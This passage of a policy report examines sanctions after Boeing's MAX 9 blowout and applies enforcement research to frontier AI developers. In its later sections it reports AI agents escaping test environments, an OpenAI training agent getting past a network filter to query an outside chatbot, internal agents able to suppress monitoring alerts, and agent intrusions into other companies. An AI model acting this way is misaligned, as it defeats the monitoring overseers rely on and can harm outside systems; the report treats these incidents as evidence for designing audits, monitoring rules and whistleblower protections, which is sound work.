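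The families' lawyer complains that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023. No judge decided whether the 2021 agreement should have included a monitor.

### Why the second oversight suit failed

Zurn also decided the shareholders' second suit, over the blowout, and dismissed it on August 13, 2026. They had sued thirteen officers and ten of the board's twelve directors. As in the Blue Bell case, they had not first asked the board to sue, so the oversight claim depended on whether enough of the directors probably faced liability for bad faith.

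By then the board discussed safety at every meeting. Its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, including three times in the week after the blowout. The shareholders had obtained many of the reports the directors received, and described them in 95 pages of their complaint. They argued that nearly every report of a manufacturing problem was a red flag that the board had ignored.

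Zurn examined the warnings by subject and rejected them for different reasons.

| Subject of the reports | What the directors knew | Why it did not show bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced staff, supplier defects and repairs | These problems were slowing production and could lead to mistakes | Zurn treated them as business risks, not signs that Boeing was breaking the law |
| Records of removed parts | The FAA had opened formal actions against Boeing | The complaint did not show that the directors knew what the actions concerned |
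| Staff wrongly certifying that they had completed a step | The problem had persisted from 2021 to 2023 | Managers were investigating causes and training staff |
| Stray objects in aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, pressure on safety staff | Boeing had problems in each area | The complaint did not connect them to the blowout |

The shareholders also claimed that the board had knowingly set production targets Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Zurn noted that managers had repeatedly delayed production increases. In her view, the targets were business decisions, and their flexibility suggested that the board was responding to risk.

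The ruling protects boards that ask for detailed reports, but the first two rows of the table cover the problems closest to the missing bolts. The accident began with the repair of a supplier's mistake, and Boeing staff then failed to record the removal. Directors who knew that the FAA had opened formal actions, but not what they concerned, were safer in court than directors who had found out and done nothing. Finding out and acting would also have protected the directors and been much better for passengers.

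The case for bad faith was strongest on false certifications. In 2023 managers told the board that their efforts had not yet produced a meaningful improvement. Zurn still thought that managers were working on the problem and that the board did not have to act. This is consistent with the McDonald's ruling, under which even a very poor response is not bad faith.

No court has heard the witnesses, and a Delaware judge halted the shareholders' requests for further records in June 2025 (Montgomery, 2025, *Boeing Wins Discovery Stay In Chancery Derivative Suit*). Three pension funds have appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court (Corso, 2026, *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court*).

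Investors have also sued Boeing under federal securities law over its statements about safety. Stempel (2026) reports in *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* that an appeals court withdrew one group's permission to sue as a class in July 2026 because the group's method of calculating damages was inadequate. Mondaq's *Northern District Of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action* reports that a judge in another case let some claims about the crashes proceed but dismissed those based on 251 statements connected with the blowout.

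### What changed at Boeing

The clearest changes were to the board and the information it received. In 2018 staff complaints about safety had no route to the directors. By 2023 the safety committee received reports on accidents, defects and a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up. Staff made fewer reports through it in 2023 than in 2022, which could mean that they found fewer problems or that they trusted the channel less.

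There is much less evidence of improvement in the factories before the blowout. The FAA's audit and the expert panel both found serious weaknesses, and the rate of false certifications had not improved. Prosecutors did see meaningful progress by May 2025, after more than a year of closer FAA supervision.

The FAA's limit on production probably gave Boeing a stronger financial reason to improve than the fines did. If each 737 MAX brings in $50 million on delivery, holding production four aircraft a month below plan would delay $200 million of revenue every month, whereas the 2025 penalty was a single payment of $243.6 million. The actual cost is uncertain, because a strike and other problems kept Boeing below the limit for much of 2024. The limit stayed in place until October 2025, when the FAA raised it to 42 aircraft a month.

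An earlier FAA settlement gave Boeing a much weaker incentive. In May 2021, Boeing agreed to pay about $27 million over poor oversight of its suppliers, or $17 million if it completed certain corrections. The discount depended on what Boeing did after signing, as Jennings recommends, but Boeing could earn it without showing that suppliers were sending fewer defective parts.

These sanctions penalized individuals very little. Several leaders left after the blowout, including the chief executive, Dave Calhoun, but no court or prosecutor forced them out. The 2025 agreement may put individuals at more risk. When it ends, Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify to the government that the company has met its compliance obligations, and knowingly lying in that certification is a crime. The agreement also requires at least 80 percent of the directors to meet in person with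 any victims' families who wish to attend.

### Better oversight or better records

One view is that the sanctions worked reasonably well on the board, and the blowout was a manufacturing failure the directors did not knowingly allow. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises companies, emphasises that Boeing thoroughly overhauled its oversight after the crashes. The safety committee met within a day of the blowout and sent members to inspect the factory less than two weeks later. Boeing has more than 150,000 employees, and even an excellent board cannot check individual tasks such as the replacement of four bolts.

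The more critical view is that the reforms improved Boeing's records more than its aircraft. Directors received reports for years about false certifications, inexperienced staff and defective fuselages, yet an aircraft still left the factory without the bolts. Those reports then helped the directors win in court. Keeping such records also costs a company far less than fixing the problems. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to set up effective ways to fix problems and to record their discussions as they happen.

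Before the ruling, some lawyers argued that directors should face stiffer liability when a company fails again after promising reforms (Bloomberg Government, *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit*, 2026). This would give directors more reason to check whether reforms work, but it could also discourage them from promising any. Zurn's ruling gives the theory little support.

The two views are compatible, because directors can act in good faith without making a factory much safer. The available evidence suggests that the board received better information, but that results on the factory floor were weak until at least January 2024. The reports had some substance, since managers told the board plainly that one of the main problems was not improving. But the directors lacked a strong legal reason to insist on results.

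### What one company's experience can show

At Boeing, a specialist committee and frequent reports did not guarantee that the company would fix the problems the reports described. Prosecutors, who had no monitor, noticed a serious gap in Boeing's compliance programme only after an accident. After a judge rejected one settlement as inadequate, the next had weaker outside supervision.

The case cannot show how safe Boeing would have been without the sanctions. Several of them overlapped with closer FAA supervision, and Boeing lost many experienced workers because of the pandemic just as the reforms began. To separate these effects, a researcher would need defect rates from before and after the reforms, and from similar manufacturers that faced no sanctions.

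The crashes and the blowout also had different causes. Prosecutors wrote the 2021 agreement to stop Boeing from deceiving regulators about an aircraft's design, whereas the bolts went missing during an ordinary repair. Even if prosecutors had required a monitor, they might have limited the job to Boeing's dealings with the FAA, which the monitor could have done well without examining a repair record in Renton.

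## Which sanctions would change safety decisions at frontier AI companies

Studies of factories, mines and other workplaces suggest that companies respond more to how likely an inspector is to find a problem than to the size of the penalty. At a frontier AI developer, that likelihood is low for most safety decisions because few outsiders can see the company's tests or how its staff use unreleased models. Sanctions are therefore more likely to work alongside measures that reveal such information, such as audits, legal protection for staff who raise concerns, or lower penalties for prompt disclosure.

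### Evidence from other industries

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime, including breaches of civil and regulatory law. It compared new laws, punishments such as fines and prosecutions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations reduced offending more consistently, among both companies and individuals.

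The evidence behind this is thin. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier and longer report by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), the company-level result for combinations rests on six studies. Their average correlation was about 0.11, which would explain roughly 1 percent of the differences between companies. All six studies looked at a single point in time, so they cannot show that enforcement changed anyone's conduct. Four of the 25 average effects that Simpson and colleagues calculated were statistically significant, and about one would be significant by chance even if nothing worked.

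The results for regulatory policy also conflict. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large benefit, but eighteen that measured correlations found, if anything, slightly more offending where there was more regulation. That may be because regulators visit the worst companies most often.

The criminologist John Braithwaite called the 2016 conclusions credible, although they support his own theory that regulators should mix persuasion with punishment. His main criticism (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016) is that researchers should measure harm instead of crime. Governments care less about how many safety rules employers break than about how many workers are hurt or killed. The same applies to AI, because a developer could file every report on time and still let its agents escape.

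Newer reviews of workplace safety measure effects on injuries. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, found that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury than uninspected ones (plausible range 3 to 43 percent). They also cite evidence that an inspector's first visit improves compliance the most, which is mildly encouraging for the AI industry because it has had few inspections.

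Inspections seem to work only when they result in penalties. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) reviewed 43 studies of occupational health and safety enforcement. According to the Institute for Work & Health, they found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. Weaker evidence suggested that inspections without penalties had no effect.

Higher penalties also seem to need more frequent inspections to improve safety. In *Regulation enforcement*, Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022) studied mines between 2004 and 2009 and found that higher penalties did not make them safer while the inspection rate stayed the same, but accidents fell significantly when inspectors came more often at the higher penalty rates. This does not quite fit the deterrence formula, in which doubling the sanction, *S*, has the same effect as doubling its probability, *p*. Managers may ignore a penalty they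 think they will never face, and inspectors point out dangers that managers had missed.

The handbook chapter *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021) concludes that fines seem to deter companies only briefly, and only when they are very high. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time and found limited, mixed evidence that sanctions prevent further offences.

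The case for inspecting AI developers is therefore reasonable but indirect. A factory inspector can recognize an unguarded saw, but there is no agreed standard for containing an AI agent. An inspector could reliably check whether monitoring was on, but would find it much harder to judge whether it was good enough.

### What publicity can do

From 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, usually issued press releases only for penalties above a cutoff of about $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below it were much alike except for the publicity, so any later differences between workplaces near the first group and those near the second probably came from the publicity.

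After an OSHA press release about one facility, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other facilities in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) compares this with a typical OSHA inspection, which reduces later violations at the inspected facility by 48 percent. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

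The improvement occurred only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association. Johnson attributes this to employers wanting to avoid costly responses from their workers, who could use the bad publicity to make demands. AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but the best of them can easily find another job. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticising the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week, without any fine or court order. But staff who own shares also have a reason to keep bad news quiet.

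Publicity may already have had a similar effect among AI developers, since Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the attack on Hugging Face and found three intrusions it had missed. But SB 53 makes little use of publicity, because incident reports to the state are confidential and California will publish only an anonymous annual summary. Anonymity makes sense when companies report their own incidents, because naming them would discourage further reports. OSHA named employers only after its own inspectors had found violations, and a state could do the same with AI developers if it had inspectors.

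### Four safety decisions compared

The table applies this evidence and the law as of November 2026 to four decisions. The entries are rough judgments because no developer has yet faced a completed case about any of these decisions.

| Decision | Sanction most likely to reach it | Who would feel it | Chance that an authority finds out | Time before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing a test environment | Penalty after an audit; damages if agents harm somebody | The company | Low, unless the agents damage someone else's systems | Up to a year for an annual audit, years for damages |
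| Using a model internally before release | Penalty for breaking the published framework or misleading the state | The company | Very low without a whistleblower | At least three months |
| Reporting an incident | Penalty for a late or missing report; prosecution for lying to investigators | The company, and any individual who lies | Fair if there is an outside victim, otherwise low | Deadlines of 72 hours to 15 days, then months or years to enforce them |
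| Delaying a training run or release | Court order, or an EU order restricting the model | The company, including staff who own shares | Certain for a release, low for a training run | Weeks or months for a temporary order, years for a fine |

**Sealing a test environment.** If California's figures are right, OpenAI had published only about a third of the test-environment escapes it had noticed, and nobody knows how many it missed.

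An audit could cheaply raise the chance of detection. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 risky tests a year and leaves monitoring off in 50 of them. An auditor who checked 60 tests at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95^60), though the auditor would need a complete list of tests. In the earlier example of the $50 million containment fix, the sanction needed to deter the developer would fall from $500 million to about $53 million, which is still far more than the $1 million maximum in SB 53.

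Damages suits add some pressure when AI agents harm an outsider who is willing to sue. Law professor Ryan Calo expects courts to require proof of carelessness if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. He thinks negligence law can still push developers towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

The decision to use a model internally is the hardest for any sanction to influence. A model used only by its developer's staff has no customers to complain and no launch date to attract attention. The EU AI Act's research exemption may cover it, and a company can greatly expand its use of a model between the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its AI model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

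The employees best placed to object to a company's internal use of an unreleased model may be reluctant to, because the model does much of their work while the risk falls mostly on others. California might never have learned that OpenAI's internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts if OpenAI had not disclosed it. A useful rule would require a named officer to approve each major internal use in writing. An auditor could then check a dated document instead of trying to reconstruct what staff had done.

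**Reporting an incident.** Reporting is easier to enforce than the other three decisions because the law can set a deadline and an authority can check whether the company met it. But a report may lead to a much larger sanction than the fine for not reporting. If a developer expects a report to raise its risk of a $600 million penalty by 10 percentage points, reporting has an expected cost of $60 million. SB 53's $1 million fine would offset very little of that.

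When addressing a risk would delay a training run or release, a company can gain more by ignoring the risk than it would expect to lose in fines. OpenAI was taking in about $5.8 billion a month, based on the revenue Axios reported in September 2026. If delaying a new model by a month cost it 5 percent of one month's revenue, it would lose about $290 million. With a 10 percent chance of a sanction, the fine would have to exceed $2.9 billion to outweigh that loss, which is more than the roughly $2.1 billion maximum under the EU AI Act.

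A court order could cost a company enough to change its decision, but a court needs evidence that the model is dangerous. The public doesn't see the warnings that staff gave before a release, and a suit can come long afterward. Florida, for example, filed its allegations about the rushed launch of GPT-4o two years after the launch. For a training run, the authority may not even know that there is a decision to challenge.

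### Developers that paused without an order

In August and September 2026, developers delayed valuable work although no court or regulator had publicly ordered them to. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and held back its largest planned such run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

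On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

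SB 53's fines are very unlikely to explain these decisions, since delaying a company's largest training run almost certainly costs more than $1 million. Several other causes are plausible:

- **Publicity:** the Hugging Face attack made news around the world, and another attack would have looked much worse.
- **Customers:** a business that lets an AI agent use its accounts and files needs to trust the developer's controls.
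- **Staff:** the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. He left after Anthropic announced its pause, so his resignation did not cause it, but other staff may have raised similar concerns earlier.
- **Legal risk:** more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack, as Axios reported in August, and the European Commission had just gained the power to fine model providers.
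- **The companies' own safety:** an agent that can break into another company can also damage its developer's systems.

These causes occurred within weeks of each other, and companies rarely publish their private reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which also delayed a model, had all disclosed intrusions by their own agents. A company learns from an intrusion that its containment is weak, but it also faces journalists, worried customers and lawyers. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to find a developer that discovered the same weakness in private, which would be difficult.

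The timing gives some indication of what caused the pauses. California sued in November, after the pauses, so the suit itself cannot have caused them, although OpenAI may well have expected one. The pause after September 20 came within days of a new escape, which suggests that technical evidence mattered. But managers had already spent two months dealing with the consequences of the first attack when they received that evidence.

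The pauses are good evidence that developers can act faster than any court, but weaker evidence that they would keep doing so. The companies chose when to stop and restart, and competitors could catch up during a pause. In February 2026, months before the attack, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

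In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American factories regulated under the Clean Air Act. They found that factories that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with poor records were less likely to keep their word. For AI developers, this favours routine inspection of every company over leaving the willing ones alone and threatening the rest.

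### Combining audits, staff warnings and signed statements

An audit is worth little if the auditor wants to please the company. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

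Illinois will let each AI developer hire its own auditor, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could instead assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and recheck a sample of their work. Penalties for misleading an auditor would also help, because a developer controls the logs and the list of tests. The Gujarat auditors still had a great advantage because they measured smoke and waste water against fixed limits, and AI safety has few limits of that kind.

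Staff can reveal things that an auditor would never think to ask about. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17 percent of the cases, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main American financial regulator, revealed 7 percent. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The study could count only discovered frauds, but the difference suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

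SB 53 protects staff from retaliation but offers no reward for reporting. Its protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. An engineer on another team who sees agents reaching the internet might not qualify. General California law would protect her if she reasonably believed the company was breaking the law, but many dangerous tests are legal.

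Legal protection also cannot replace what a whistleblower could lose. An employee may hold shares worth millions of dollars and have only a few other possible employers in her field. She can sue if the company dismisses her, but will struggle to prove that a competitor refused to hire her because she reported it. A reward of 10 to 30 percent of any penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission pays for major tips, would do little to offset these losses under SB 53, because she could receive at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine.

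Whistleblowing becomes more powerful when an executive has to sign a safety statement. Executive certification is hard to enforce because prosecutors must usually prove the signatory knew the statement was false. An engineer's written warning, sent before the signature, could supply that proof. Suppose an officer must certify every quarter that all risky tests had working monitors, and an engineer tells him in writing that one did not. He can investigate, correct the statement or refuse to sign, but if he signs anyway, he cannot later say that nobody told him. This combination deals much better with deliberate neglect than with misunderstanding, which is what OpenAI says happened in July.

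### Whether sanctions would suppress disclosure

Legislators can weaken a company's reason to hide an incident by reducing the penalty for prompt reporting and increasing it for concealment. Assume that a report always leads to a penalty. A company that cares only about money will then report if

*r* × *S* < *q* × (*S* + *C*)

where *S* is the full penalty, *r* the share of it that a reporting company pays, *q* the chance that the authorities find out anyway, and *C* the extra penalty for concealment.

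Suppose the full penalty for a violation is $600 million and the chance of discovery is 30 percent. With no added penalty for concealment, staying silent has an expected cost of $180 million, so the company would save money by reporting only if doing so cut its penalty by more than 70 percent. If concealment adds another $600 million, the expected cost of silence rises to $360 million, and a cut of just over 40 percent is enough. If protected whistleblowers also raise the chance of discovery to 50 percent, the expected cost of silence reaches $600 million, the same as the full penalty for the violation, so even a very small cut would be enough.

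The reduction does not necessarily weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. In the second case the company is certain to pay almost $360 million, whereas under the old rule a company that could hide the incident had an expected payment of $180 million.

However, the scheme gives companies a reason not to look for escapes. A company that never looks has nothing to conceal, so it risks only the ordinary penalty and can expect to pay $180 million. Looking would cost it almost twice as much. A reduction for disclosure can therefore discourage monitoring unless the law also requires a minimum level of it and penalizes a missing log about as severely as a hidden incident. The objection that sanctions suppress disclosure is strong against a simple fine for each escape but much weaker against a scheme that requires monitoring.

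American aviation encourages pilots to report smaller failures by waiving some penalties. Pilots can report a mistake to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. If they report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could waive penalties for escapes that harmed nobody, provided the developer had kept its monitors on, but leave the developer liable for an attack on another company.

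### Whether careful developers would bear most of the burden

A developer with a detailed safety framework and thorough logs gives the authorities more to sue over than one with a vague framework and no logs. OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out is partly about this. The more thorough developer is most at risk when an authority compares companies by how many incidents they report.

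Comparing developers by the share of monitored tests in which agents escaped is fairer than comparing their total escapes. Suppose one developer monitors all of its 10,000 tests and finds 80 escapes, while a competitor monitors only 500 of its 10,000 tests and finds 5. Agents escaped in 1 percent of the competitor's monitored tests, compared with 0.8 percent of the first developer's, even though the competitor found fewer escapes. If the competitor's other tests were similar, it had about 100 escapes and missed about 95 of them. A regulator can make this comparison only if every developer has to disclose how much it monitors.

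In some industries, a small group of companies commits many of the violations. Kluin and colleagues describe a study of 567 Dutch companies that handled dangerous chemicals, in which 11 percent committed about a third of the detected violations between 2007 and 2021. Inspectors could concentrate on companies like these, but only after visiting enough others to identify them. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect them all.

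It is harder to make small or foreign developers comply. *What makes businesses comply in developed countries?* (Serna Castano, 2024) previews a review of 145 studies and reports that larger companies tend to comply more, though about 60 percent of the studies looked only at correlations, so size may not be the cause. SB 53's revenue threshold gives a reckless start-up with enough computing power to train a frontier model fewer duties than a large, careful company, even though revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a model can do. State law is also difficult to enforce against a foreign company that publishes a model for anyone to download and has no American assets to seize.

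A uniform minimum would at least prevent developers from gaining an advantage by promising less. Every company above the computing threshold would have to keep complete logs and monitor its riskiest tests, whatever its own framework required. Careful developers already do much of this, so most of the new cost would fall on the others.

### Harm that no later penalty can undo

A fine or damages award cannot reverse a catastrophe, and if a developer could not pay the full amount, the threat influences it only up to what it could lose. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes shared liability, somewhat like that of American nuclear operators. If a developer went bankrupt, the other frontier developers would cover whatever it could not pay, each in proportion to its own risk. They would therefore gain by watching each other and sharing safety techniques.

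The proposal would help most with large but survivable losses. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which no group of AI developers could pay. Developers also see little of each other's tests, and giving them access could expose trade secrets or help them collude. A developer that already expected any disaster to bankrupt it would have no new reason to be careful unless its competitors could restrain it.

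For harm on that scale, the penalty has to come before the harm. Police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone. A law could likewise penalise a developer for starting a dangerous test without a containment check, or a very large training run without telling a regulator, even if nothing goes wrong. The penalty could be moderate, because the developer would still be solvent and an inspector could prove the violation from a few records. In some cases the regulator would also need the power to stop the run until the developer had done the check.

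This approach would sometimes delay safe work. If the regulator could not distinguish a dangerous training run from a harmless one, it would either approve nearly everything or hold up useful models for months. A narrow rule would limit the damage. For example, a rule could require working monitors for tests in which an AI agent has hacking tools and its safeguards are off, which would take a developer very little time. A general power to halt training would cause much longer delays and depend on a judgment that nobody can yet make reliably.
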